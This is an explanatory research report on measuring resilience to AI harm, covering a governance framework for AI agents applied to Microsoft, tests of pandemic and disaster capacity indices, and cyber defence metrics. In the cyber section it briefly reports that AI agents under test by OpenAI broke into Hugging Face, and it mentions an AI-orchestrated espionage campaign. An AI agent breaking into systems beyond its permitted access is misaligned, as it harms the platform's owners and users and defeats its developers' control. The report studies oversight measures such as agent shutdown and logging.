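The framework applies to AI agents, which plan and use tools to carry out tasks, often with little supervision. It keeps SCAF's categories and has 16 indicators.

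| Category | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | How widely customers use the company's agents; how much agents may do without approval; whether the company presents them as workers; limits on permitted uses |
| Coping capacity | Ways to stop an agent; logs of its actions; human review of high-risk decisions; repair of harm or compensation for it |
| Adaptive capacity | Verified identity and permissions for each agent; public incident reporting; rewards for outsiders who find faults; risk thresholds set in advance; tests of capabilities; attempts by outside testers to make agents misbehave |
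| Transformative capacity (part of adaptive) | Defensive AI tools that benefit others; controls that customers can set themselves |

Fourteen of the indicators group recommendations from a 2026 guide to managing the risks of AI agents, by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. Simons and colleagues added two more, one on how widely customers use the agents and one on defensive tools, because the guide had little on vulnerability or transformation. They also searched documents from 201 companies and read the documents from the six companies with the most matches, to learn which practices companies disclose at all.

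A higher value is usually better, but for the first three vulnerability indicators it is worse. A company therefore scores worse on these indicators as its agents become more popular, even if they are safer than its competitors'. This is reasonable for measuring how much damage a failure could do, but it means the indicators can't simply be added up to show which company behaves best.

### The Microsoft trial

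Simons and colleagues tried the framework on 21 public Microsoft documents, including security blogs, governance reports and material promoting the use of agents. The latest was from May 2026. They searched the documents for 306 keywords, read the matches, and kept 142 excerpts that fitted an indicator. They chose Microsoft partly because it publishes so much about AI governance, which makes it harder to blame gaps on a general shortage of documents.

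Microsoft's documents cover resilience most fully where it suits the company's product strategy. They describe in detail how customers can give each agent an identity and restrict its permissions, how agents' actions are logged, how Microsoft tests agents, and which security products it sells. All of these help sell agents to large organisations, which won't want software acting on their files if they cannot trace or control it.

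Coverage was weakest where a promise could cost the company money or restrict its plans. Simons and colleagues found no commitment to shut agents down in an emergency. Microsoft did describe tools that block individual risky actions, so the gap is more in the obligation to intervene than in the technical ability to do so. In the documents, "remediation" generally meant fixing a security problem rather than compensating people an agent had harmed.

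Microsoft also disclosed little about incidents. It reported that none of its "incident-level events" in 2024 resulted from an AI malfunction, but this is hard to assess without knowing what counts as such an event. Its risk thresholds do not automatically rule out releasing any model. A model at the critical level, which includes the ability to fully automate AI research, would face further review and safeguards.

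The number of excerpts was a poor guide to the strength of a commitment. Risk thresholds had the most excerpts, at 25, and repair or compensation had the fourth most, at 15, but the researchers judged both to be weak. Simons and colleagues suggest that the amount of evidence for each indicator could show where governance suits a company's products. Given their results, a reader would probably still have to judge what each passage promises.

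Some evidence also counts towards more than one indicator. Microsoft's system for checking agents' actions while they run appears under stopping agents, logging and defensive tools. The defensive tools indicator is defined as covering tools that strengthen defences beyond the company's own products, but this system protects customers who use Microsoft's agents. It is valuable to them, but it mostly reduces a risk that Microsoft's own products helped to create.

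### Comparing the two methods

The Observatory covers over a thousand companies but collects little about each. It can show that data infrastructure companies rarely mention AI risk, but not whether they could switch to another supplier. The company version of SCAF covers more useful questions, such as who can stop an agent and who pays for the damage, but it has been tried on only one company. Testing whether independent coders would assign the same excerpts to the same indicators has been left for later work.

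Researchers could use the Observatory to identify suppliers that many infrastructure companies name, then use the company version of SCAF to examine what those suppliers promise. Microsoft would be a sensible place to start because it is the AI supplier named most often in British reports.

Both methods measure what companies disclose, so neither can show that a disclosed control works or that an undisclosed one is missing. Simons and colleagues nevertheless think that measures a company doesn't mention are less likely to exist than those it does. This assumption is fair for measures a company would want to advertise, such as a reward for finding faults in its agents, but weaker for emergency shutdown procedures, which a company might keep private so that attackers cannot plan around them. Annual reports carry more legal risk than product blogs, which encourages companies to be accurate but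 also vague. Product blogs are more specific, but companies write them to sell products.

### Linking the indicators to incidents

Simons and colleagues propose testing whether companies that cover more of the indicators have fewer or less severe incidents involving AI agents. This would mainly test predictive validity, although they describe it as a way to establish construct validity. A researcher would score a group of companies on documents from one year and then count their incidents over the following year or two. The scorers should not know which companies later had incidents, because that could bias the scores.

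Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents with filings. Their matched data provide much of what is needed to test whether disclosure is followed by fewer incidents, but their study did not run that test.

The main difficulty is comparing companies fairly. A company with a hundred times as many agents will probably have more incidents even if each agent is safer, so the researcher needs a rate, such as incidents per million tasks, but companies rarely publish the number of tasks. Incident databases also depend on news coverage, which favours large companies in English-speaking countries. Good logging could even appear to cause harm, because a company that logs its agents' actions carefully may discover and report more failures, just as European firms with their own security staff reported more cyber incidents.

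Many incidents can't be linked to a company. Chincholikar and Chawla started with 1,389 incidents, but they could not identify a firm in 398 and could not match the organisation with enough confidence in another 400. A first study would probably have too few companies and too few agent incidents to test 16 indicators separately. It would do better to choose two or three in advance, such as the means of stopping an agent and human review of high-risk decisions, and to compare both the number of incidents and how long they lasted.

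Better records of AI incidents would help more than refining the keywords. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the non-profit Future Society and several other groups want a national database where American companies could report AI incidents. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI incidents to the form on which American listed companies must already report material cyberattacks within four days. That would produce dated records from the companies, but only of incidents that matter to investors. A test of societal resilience would also need reports from the hospitals, water companies and other customers that had to cope when an agent failed.

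## Whether capacity scores predicted losses in past disasters

Nobody has yet scored countries on their capacity to absorb AI harm and compared those scores with the harm that followed. The closest available test comes from epidemics, storms and floods, where researchers have compared capacity scores with actual losses. The results are mixed. Several carefully designed indices gave better scores, at least once, to the places that lost more, and the best-known failure depended partly on how well countries counted their dead.

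### The Global Health Security Index

The Global Health Security Index, which supplied many of the scores in the Australian trial of SCAF, came out in October 2019, at about the time the COVID-19 pandemic began. The pandemic was an unusually clean test of the index because nobody could have adjusted the scores to fit the outcome. Three organisations produced the index: the Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American non-profit), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit.

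A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries developed the framework, which has 34 indicators in six categories. The categories cover preventing the release of dangerous pathogens, detecting outbreaks early, responding quickly, treating patients and protecting health workers, following international norms, and the country's general risk environment.

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average country scored about 40 out of 100 on the index in 2019. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, followed by the Netherlands, Australia and Canada. The United States also ranked first in four of the six categories. New Zealand was joint 35th, with 54.0.

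### The first COVID-19 tests

Abbey and colleagues compared these scores with how 36 OECD countries were doing on 15 May 2020. They ranked the countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries, then averaged the four ranks. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th and the Netherlands last. The correlation between this ranking and the index ranking was −0.41, so countries ranked as better prepared tended to do worse.

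The ranking was seriously flawed because recoveries counted for a quarter of each country's result, as much as deaths did, and the recovery data were unreliable. The Netherlands had a recorded recovery rate of 0.35%, almost certainly because the authorities were not tracking recoveries. New Zealand's was 124%, which is impossible.

The index did little better in a test that used deaths alone. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a correlation of 0.31 between the index and deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. The correlation was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary World Health Organization assessment of countries' readiness for epidemics. Both correlations are weak and have the wrong sign, since countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per million. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly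 developed countries fared worse*, the index failed most of the published tests.

The result depended heavily on when the correlation was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the main EU countries and the United Kingdom over time. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between index scores and death rates was 0.52, again in the wrong direction, with higher death rates in higher-scoring countries. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, with lower death rates in higher-scoring countries.

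The virus probably reached the best-connected countries first, so death rates from May 2020 partly measure how long it had been spreading in each country. By July 2021, vaccines may also have helped the countries with higher scores. The European sample is small, but it shows how easily a test run in the middle of a disaster can give the wrong answer.

### Trust and infections in 177 countries

The most thorough test to find no benefit from preparedness was in the *Lancet*. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, studied 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They used estimates of infections and deaths that already allowed for cases and deaths missing from official figures. They then separated the two parts of a country's death rate:

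deaths per person = infections per person × deaths per infection

This separates preventing infection from keeping infected people alive. Taiwan and Vietnam, for example, had few infections, but an unusually high share of those infected died, while Georgia and Qatar had the opposite pattern.

Next, the researchers adjusted for conditions that governments mostly can't change during a pandemic. For infections, these included the season, altitude, crowding and national income. For deaths per infection, they included income, the population's general health and, above all, age, which explained 47% of the variation between countries. The researchers then tested 28 indicators, one at a time, against the differences that remained.

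None of the preparedness scores had a meaningful link with infections or deaths per infection. Hospital beds per person, which SCAF counts under vulnerability, also showed no benefit. Even government effectiveness had no significant link with either outcome.

Trust predicted infections better than capacity scores did. Infections were lower in countries where more people trusted the government or agreed that "most people can be trusted". The link was stronger for trust in other people, which accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infections, than for trust in government, which accounted for 7.4%. Bollyky and colleagues calculated that, if these links were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40% (uncertainty range 24% to 51%). Doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by 13%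 (6% to 18%).

Neither kind of trust was linked to deaths per infection. This makes sense if trust works mainly through behaviour, because people who trust official advice may avoid catching the virus, but trust helps a patient already in intensive care much less. Middle- and high-income countries with more trust also vaccinated more of their people.

The 40% figure doesn't show how much a trust-building campaign would help, because trust in other people tends to be low in countries with high inequality and corruption, and the figure may partly reflect those conditions. Some of the trust surveys also date from 2020 or 2021, when a government's handling of the pandemic could already have changed people's answers. Still, the result held in nearly all the alternative versions of the analysis, and it is a good reason to include trust in any index of how a society would cope with an emergency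 that requires public cooperation. It is less relevant to a ransomware attack on a hospital, where backups matter more than trust.

Bollyky and colleagues suggest that the preparedness scores failed because they do not capture poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. They add that the scores were designed to identify gaps in a country's defences, not to predict outcomes. This is a fair defence of the designers, but it does not help anyone using the scores to judge which country would lose more lives.

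### How missing deaths and age changed the answer

Suppose two countries each lose 200 people per 100,000 to the virus. One records 95% of the deaths and reports 190, while the other records 40% and reports 80. A researcher who uses the official figures will conclude that the country with better records did more than twice as badly. If that country also has a much older population, it actually did better than the other, because the virus is far more dangerous to old people.

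Countries with high preparedness scores tend to have better records and older populations, and failing to adjust for either makes the index look worse at predicting losses than it is. Better records also make these countries appear to have more cyber incidents relative to other countries than they do.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct both errors. They used *excess deaths*, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, and adjusted them for age. The analysis covered 183 countries, according to the New Zealand public-health organisation PHCC, and countries with higher scores had lower mortality. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the index's makers, took part in the study, according to GHS Index, so independent confirmation is especially valuable.

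*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows how much each correction matters. The table shows how death rates 300 days after a country's first reported case differed with each additional 10% on the index. All three results adjust for income.

| Death rate | Difference per 10% on the index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3% more deaths | 7% fewer to 14% more |
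| Corrected for missing deaths | 7% fewer | 17% fewer to 4% more |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | 10% fewer | Nearly 20% fewer to no change |

Most of the change comes from correcting for missing deaths. With both corrections, the result is barely distinguishable from zero. The relationship was stronger 100 days after the first case, when each additional 10% on the index was associated with 16% fewer deaths. Counting from each country's first case also partly offsets the disadvantage of countries the virus reached early.

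Bollyky and colleagues made similar corrections, so these cannot fully explain why they found no association. Part of the reason may be that they removed the effect of income from the outcomes before testing the index, which attributes to income any variation in outcomes that income and the index could both explain. They also tested infections and deaths per infection separately, and required stronger evidence than usual because they were testing so many indicators. Their tests could therefore have missed a modest effect on total deaths.

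Many poor countries do not register every death, so researchers have to estimate excess deaths there with a model. If the model uses data on a country's income or health system, the estimates may partly build in the relationship that the researchers want to test.

### Preparedness or prosperity

In the latest test, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026), Jang, Choi and colleagues compared 59 countries from 2020 to 2024, using only countries with complete monthly death records. They measured excess deaths as a share of expected deaths, which partly adjusts for age because an older population has more expected deaths.

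Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but there was little sign of this in later years. When Jang and colleagues examined advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies scored 58 on average and emerging economies 47, so much of the original result may reflect differences between richer and poorer countries.

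Deaths that governments did not attribute to COVID-19 suggest why prosperity matters. In advanced economies, these deaths stayed close to the expected level throughout. In emerging economies, they raised total mortality by about 10% in 2020 and 2021, probably because of disrupted health care and unrecorded infections.

Jang and colleagues conclude that the index may indicate a country's broader capacity better than it predicts mortality among similar countries. The evidence supports this only partly. Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves so few in each that only a strong relationship would show up clearly. The study also used scores from the index's 2021 edition, which came out after much of the damage had happened. Two of the six categories, early detection and the risk environment, were significantly linked to lower mortality in 2021, even after the researchers allowed for economic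 group. The risk environment is also where advanced and emerging economies differ most, so that result may again partly reflect prosperity.

An apparently favourable result from before the pandemic has the same weakness. PHCC reports that the share of deaths caused by communicable diseases was 4.8% lower for every ten additional points on the 2019 index. But that share usually falls as countries get richer, whether or not they prepare for epidemics.

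The index probably helps somewhat to predict which countries would suffer most, and the early claims that preparation was useless or harmful relied on bad comparisons. But it is still unclear how much the index adds for someone who already knows a country's income. For Australia, the more relevant comparison is with other rich countries, where the evidence is weakest.

### Five American indices

Natural disasters offer many more cases than pandemics. *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* (Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues, 2016) tested five indices that score American counties or cities. It used more than 67,000 county-level disaster records from ten southeastern states from 2000 to 2012. These disasters caused over $170 billion in property losses and killed 3,394 people.

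Higher scores should go with lower losses on a resilience index and with higher losses on a vulnerability index. For property damage, the researchers adjusted for the value of the property exposed, the severity of the event and how often disasters struck the county. For deaths, they adjusted for population density instead of property value and left out severity, which was missing from many records. They also counted how often the federal government had declared a disaster in each county.

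| Index | Property damage | Deaths | Disaster declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Resilience Index for Communities | Wrong way | No clear link | Wrong way |
| Community Disaster Resilience Index | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
| Resilience Capacity Index | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
| Social Vulnerability Index, University of South Carolina | As expected | No clear link | As expected |
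| Social Vulnerability Index, Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | As expected | As expected | Wrong way |

The CDC index's results for deaths and disaster declarations pass only a loose statistical test, with about a one in ten risk of a false alarm. Bakkensen and colleagues write in their abstract that two indices explained declarations, but in their detailed results only the South Carolina index did. They consider declarations the least reliable of the three outcomes because politics affects which disasters the government declares.

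The published coefficients imply that a county one standard deviation more vulnerable on the South Carolina index had about 17% more property damage per event. One standard deviation of extra resilience on the Community Disaster Resilience Index was associated with about 15% less damage, but on the Baseline index it was associated with about 9% more. These differences are large enough to matter to a government, but scores and controls together explained only 4% to 10% of the variation in damage.

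The Baseline index's failure surprised the researchers, because its designers had chosen its 36 measures carefully and other researchers cite it widely. Its scores also correlated closely (0.81) with the Community index's in the counties that both covered. The two indexes may have performed differently because the researchers tested them on different counties. They tested the Community index on 143 counties on or near the Gulf Coast and the Baseline index on 736 across eight states. A fair comparison would require testing both on the same counties.

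There are two other reasons not to treat the table as a record of successful forecasts. The Resilience Capacity Index uses data from 2009 and 2010, too late to predict most of the losses in the study. Also, the damage analysis included only events that caused damage, and the analysis of deaths included only events that killed someone. If a resilient county's flood defences prevented a storm from doing any harm, the results would not include that success.

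### Hurricane Sandy and the CDC index

*How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?* (Rufat, Tate and colleagues, 2019) examined a single disaster in more detail: Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York and New Jersey in 2012. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) recorded who applied for aid and how badly the flood had damaged their homes. The study compared these records with vulnerability scores for small districts of the two states, using census data that described conditions before the storm.

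The study tested the South Carolina and CDC indices, an index weighted by experts, and a method that sorts districts into five profiles instead of giving each a score. One profile, for example, covers districts with vacant housing and many elderly people and nursing-home residents. The analysis accounted for maximum flood depth and for the tendency of neighbouring districts to resemble each other.

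| Method | People applying for aid | Renters with losses | Damaged homes | Loss relative to home values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina index | As expected | No clear link | As expected | No clear link |
| Expert-weighted index | As expected | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
| CDC index | No clear link | Wrong way | Wrong way | Wrong way |
| Profiles | As expected | As expected | As expected | As expected |

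On three of the four outcomes, places that the CDC index rated as more vulnerable fared better, although the index had predicted property damage correctly in the southeastern states. The index counts households without a car as vulnerable, which is reasonable in a rural county where people need to drive away from a flood. Part of the problem was that many well-off people in Manhattan live in apartment blocks and use the subway. An international index for AI risk could easily make the same mistake, for example by treating having few bank branches as a weakness in a country where almost everyone banks by phone.

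Flanagan, Hallisey and colleagues (2019), who maintain the index at the CDC, defended it in a published reply, *On the Validity of Validation*. They accept that it did not identify the most vulnerable people in this study, but argue, among other things, that it should not be judged on one storm.

They reasonably point out that poor households may lack the time or help to get through the aid system, so a district with few applications may still have suffered badly. Such unrecorded losses, like unrecorded COVID-19 deaths, would make a good vulnerability index appear to predict losses poorly. They also found 201 New York districts where the study's data showed no flooding but FEMA's own map did.

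They also argue that less vulnerable districts had more damage because the storm struck the coast first, where homes are expensive. That is less convincing, because the study controlled for flood depth, although errors in the depth data weaken that control. They reply to the point about Manhattan that the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed how vulnerable people without cars in tall buildings can be. If so, the same feature can be a serious weakness in one emergency and nearly irrelevant in another.

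The profiles did best, but Rufat had developed that method in earlier work, so other researchers need to test them on other storms. Rufat and colleagues searched a decade of literature and found only 11 earlier studies that checked vulnerability indices against real outcomes. About half of those allowed for the severity of the hazard.

### A fair test for AI

A capacity index for AI would need a test that avoids these mistakes. One possible test, mentioned earlier, would check whether hospital cyber readiness predicts the harm from a wave of AI-assisted ransomware.

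Researchers should publish the scores, the formula and the planned analysis before the attacks begin. Otherwise they might use data that the attacks have already changed, or try several versions of the index and report only the one that best predicted the damage. The plan should also set the date for measuring the damage, since the European COVID-19 results reversed within about a year.

A test of a capacity score needs a specific hazard and a specific outcome. There is no reason to expect an index of hospital backups to predict job losses or belief in false news, and a general score for "AI resilience" could appear successful by matching one of a dozen outcomes by chance. For hospital backups, a suitable outcome would be days of patient treatment lost in the three months after a ransomware attack. It may be impossible to establish whether the attackers used AI, so the researchers should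 probably include all ransomware attacks and analyse the confirmed AI cases separately.

They also have to count losses in the same way everywhere. Reports from the hospitals' security teams would repeat the problem with COVID-19 deaths, because hospitals with good teams would find and report more attacks. Treatment records, which hospitals keep for other reasons, would be better. Researchers could compare the number of operations during the attacks with the number in the same weeks of previous years, much as epidemiologists calculate excess deaths.

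The analysis must adjust for exposure, because a country with 2,000 hospitals on computer networks has more to lose than one with 50. But adjusting for how quickly each hospital installed security patches would remove part of the effect being measured, since fast patching is one of the main ways readiness prevents harm. It is harder to decide whether to adjust for the number of attempted attacks, which measures exposure but also depends partly on readiness because criminals prefer easy targets.

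Finally, the index should have to beat a simple rival, and national income is the obvious choice. Researchers could fit two formulas:

ln(loss) = a + b × ln(income) + c × ln(exposure)

ln(loss) = a + b × ln(income) + c × ln(exposure) + d × readiness score

ln is the natural logarithm, which keeps a few enormous losses from dominating the result, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are numbers estimated from the data. If readiness protects hospitals, *d* should be negative. A better test is whether adding the readiness score reduces the formula's errors on countries not used to estimate it. If it doesn't, a government could save the cost of the index and use national income instead. Flanagan and colleagues' reply suggests another useful comparison. The CDC index is meant to be used alongside local officials' knowledge, so researchers could ask hospital managers in advance how they expect to cope, and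 see whether the index improves on their answers.

Even a well-designed test may include too few countries to detect a correlation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, researchers need about 30 countries. For a correlation of 0.3 they need about 85, and for 0.2 about 190, nearly every country. A test with 40 countries that finds no significant correlation is therefore weak evidence that an index is useless.

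Comparing individual hospitals would provide far more cases, as comparing counties did for American disasters. This works well for differences between hospitals, such as offline backups, but badly for national conditions, such as the quality of a government's cyber-response team. All hospitals in a country share the same team, so a study of 3,000 hospitals in three countries could compare only three teams.

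### Exercises and near misses

Serious AI disasters are rare, but exercises can provide some of the missing evidence. An outside team could switch off a hospital's main computer system without warning, under controlled conditions, and measure how long the staff take to restore patient records from backup. Running the same exercise in 200 hospitals would show whether those with high readiness scores recover faster. It would also reveal practical problems that a score can't, such as a backup password that only one employee knows.

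A good exercise result does not prove that a hospital is resilient. Hospitals that volunteer may be better prepared than the rest, and organisers tend to avoid scenarios that could hurt patients. A real attacker may also strike several hospitals at once, so that they all need the same outside experts. Researchers therefore have to check both that scores predict exercise results and that exercise results predict losses in real attacks. If each correlation is 0.5 and scores and losses have no other connection, the correlation between scores and losses is only 0.25.

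Near misses are more common than disasters and involve real attackers. Suppose criminals use an AI agent to break into a hospital's network, but a nurse notices something odd and the security team disconnects the affected machines within ten minutes. Investigators could record how the attackers got in, which defences failed and what stopped them. If alert staff stop most of these attacks and an expensive detection system stops hardly any, an index that gives points for buying the system probably needs changing.

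The number of near misses is a poor measure of safety, however, because it also depends on how many attacks a hospital notices. The share of detected break-ins that staff stop before patients are affected is more informative, though it still leaves out undetected attacks. Regulators could partly correct for this by having testers run the same simulated break-in at every hospital and recording how many hospitals notice it.

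Large failures unrelated to AI can also be used to test capacity scores. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 hit many organisations with the same problem at almost the same time. Researchers could take readiness scores from before the failure, adjust for how many of each organisation's machines ran the software, and see whether higher scorers restored their services sooner. This would test recovery but not the ability to keep an attacker out, and an AI-assisted attacker might also damage the backups. But the data would come from a real emergency, and if an index failed to predict recovery from a faulty update, researchers would need to explain why before anyone relied on it for something worse.

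## Cyber defence capacity under AI-enabled attack

Cyberattacks happen every day, attackers already use AI in some of them, and computers log when events occur. Researchers can therefore observe how a country's defences perform against real AI-enabled attacks. For AI-assisted biological attacks, they have only exercises and past epidemics to study.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it called the first espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Raieste and colleagues note that outside commentators disputed how much the model had done by itself. Researchers can measure how fast defenders respond without settling such disputes.

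Response times matter to AI developers too. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. The article also describes an industry letter from that August, which predicted more frequent and more complicated AI-enabled attacks within months but argued that AI was also giving defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses. If defenders are gaining more from AI than attackers, their response times should improve relative to the speed of attacks.

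### What the Global Cybersecurity Index counts

The best-known national score is the Global Cybersecurity Index, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU. It has five parts, each worth 20 points: laws on cybercrime and data; technical bodies such as a national incident-response team; a national strategy and an agency to run it; training and public awareness; and cooperation with other countries and companies. Governments fill in a questionnaire and send supporting documents, which the ITU checks.

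The 2024 Global Cybersecurity Index replaced ranks with five tiers, a sensible change that keeps governments from treating a rise of two places as progress. But 46 of the 194 countries scored at least 95 out of 100, which put them in the top tier. Rwanda and Tanzania are in it with Estonia and the United States, while Canada and Switzerland are one tier below. The tiers may accurately compare countries' laws and institutions, but probably not how fast their hospitals would recover from ransomware.

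The ITU presents the index as a measure of commitment, and its method does not include testing the scores against losses from attacks. Such a test would be difficult because the top 46 countries differ by at most five points, which leaves little variation to compare with their losses. Attacks can also raise a country's score, because governments tend to pass laws and set up agencies after a bad one, as Estonia did after the 2007 attacks. Comparing today's scores with past attacks could therefore wrongly suggest that better laws lead to more attacks. The index is probably most useful at the bottom, where a low score can mean that a country has no response team.

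In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that having controls was not enough and that leaders needed to be confident they would work in a real incident, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Checking whether controls would work requires measuring how well they perform.

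### Time to patch

When a company announces a flaw in its software, it usually releases a patch at about the same time, which customers have to install before attackers work out how to use the flaw. Among flaws that attackers exploited widely, the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from about two months in 2018–19 to five days in 2023, according to industry data that Raieste and colleagues cite. Attackers now exploit some flaws before anyone has announced them.

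Patching is much slower. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. If they fix a constant proportion of the remaining flaws each day, then

share still unpatched after *t* days = 0.5^(*t* ÷ 55)

After 60 days, roughly when attacks used to start, 47% of vulnerable systems are still unpatched. If attacks start after five days instead, 94% are. So even if organisations patch as fast as before, about twice as many of their systems are exposed when attacks start. To have half of them patched by the fifth day, organisations would have to patch 11 times as fast. The real share of unpatched systems on the fifth day may be higher than the formula predicts, because many organisations patch in monthly or quarterly batches and do very little in the first week.

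These figures exaggerate the danger in one respect, since attackers never exploit most flaws. They are also weak evidence about AI, because most of the fall to five days happened before 2023, when AI models were poor at this work. AI has therefore probably sped up a trend that had other causes.

A national average for patching time would hide large differences between types of system. Companies can test and update browsers, phones and modern cloud services very quickly, while industrial controllers, medical devices and old government systems are slow to patch, as Raieste and colleagues point out. A country could halve that average by updating millions of phones without making any hospital scanner safer.

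The average also leaves out machines that nobody ever patches. Suppose a hospital has ten vulnerable machines, patches five on the fourth day and never patches the rest. Its average time to patch looks excellent at four days, but only 50% of the machines are patched within five days. The best simple indicator is probably the share of vulnerable machines patched within five days, counted only for flaws under active attack and reported separately for each type of system.

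### Time to detect and time to restore

Patching can't stop an attacker who uses a flaw before it is disclosed, so a country also needs to find intruders and recover from the damage they do. The 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's public health service shows how long both can take. The attackers entered the network on 18 March and locked its files on 14 May, so the service had eight weeks to notice them. The attackers handed over the decryption key within a week, but the service still needed until late September to restore all its servers.

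In the incidents that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2024, the median time from break-in to discovery was 11 days. The median was five days when the attackers announced themselves, as ransomware gangs do when they demand money, and 26 days when another outside party raised the alarm. A wave of ransomware could therefore shorten a country's average detection time even if its defenders got no better at finding intruders. An assessor should exclude cases in which the attackers announced themselves.

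Time to restore has a different problem, because a hospital can keep treating patients while its computers are down. Suppose Hospital A is offline for ten days but treats 80% of its usual patients by working on paper, while Hospital B restores its computers in four days but treats nobody until then. The service each one loses is

service lost = days of disruption × share of normal service missing

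Hospital B restores its computers much sooner than Hospital A, but it loses the equivalent of four days of treatment while A loses two. The same calculation works for benefit payments or electricity, as long as someone recorded the normal level of service beforehand.

Another measure is the share of systems that meet a security baseline. It is available before an attack, but it depends on who does the checking and, as the Australian figures showed, on whether the standard has changed. Britain has begun sending independent reviewers into government departments instead of relying on self-assessment. The National Audit Office reported that by 2024 they had examined 58 critical systems and found significant gaps, and that the government did not know how vulnerable at least 228 ageing systems were. Any published share of systems that meet a baseline should appear with the number left unexamined.

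### The CrowdStrike outage

An organisation can do well on all these measures and still fail because of a supplier. On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft, and left them unable to restart. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the crashed machines still needed repair, and technicians had to fix a large number by hand, one at a time.

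Many of the organisations disrupted by the CrowdStrike update would have scored highly on an index of good practice, since they had bought a respected security product and kept it up to date. Customers who had set the software to delay new versions as a precaution still received the update, because the setting did not cover this kind of file. Disruption was widespread in the United States and Australia, both in the ITU's top tier, while China largely escaped because few organisations there use CrowdStrike.

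National scores do not reflect this vulnerability because they add up the defences of separate organisations. Suppose each of a country's 100 hospitals has security software with a 5% chance of a serious failure each year. If every hospital uses a different product, about five will have a failure in a typical year, probably at different times, and neighbouring hospitals can take their patients. If all 100 use the same product, the expected number of failures is still five, but there is a 5% chance each year that every hospital fails at once. A score based on the share of hospitals with security software would be 100% in both cases.

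An assessor could count how many essential services depend on each supplier and estimate how long each service could run without it. The count would not capture differences in how well organisations recover. After the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main American rivals were mostly back to normal within two or three. That difference reflects Delta's own systems and preparations.

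The CrowdStrike outage also shows a risk of fast patching, since an update sent to every machine at once spreads any mistake it contains as quickly as it closes a flaw. Releasing updates to a small group of machines first, as CrowdStrike now does, delays the fix for the rest by some hours but prevents most of the damage from a faulty update. An index that rewards fast patching should also check whether suppliers stage their releases in this way.

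### Weaknesses in cryptography

Almost every secure connection on the internet relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without prior contact and check each other's digital signatures. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. They had already told the US government, and American agencies judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

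Both companies and the government recommend moving to *post-quantum cryptography*. The US standards agency NIST chose these newer algorithms to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break the older ones. The new algorithms use different mathematics, and the companies say they do not share the newly found weaknesses.

This makes the discovery an unusually good test of adaptive capacity. Every country received the same public warning in the same week, apparently before criminals could use the flaw, so countries can now be compared on how fast they respond. Some companies are moving very fast. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. On 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certain older keys used to authenticate websites and show visitors to affected sites a full-page warning, according to CyberScoop's *NIST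 mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration as Google phases out* (2026). Governments have mostly set later dates.

| Who | What must change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| US federal agencies | Key agreement in priority systems | 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Digital signatures in priority systems | 2031 |
| US federal agencies | Remaining systems | 2035 |
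| Australia | Use of the older algorithms ends | 2030 |
| European Union | High-risk systems | 2030 |
| United Kingdom | Highest-priority systems | 2031 |
| United Kingdom | All systems | 2035 |

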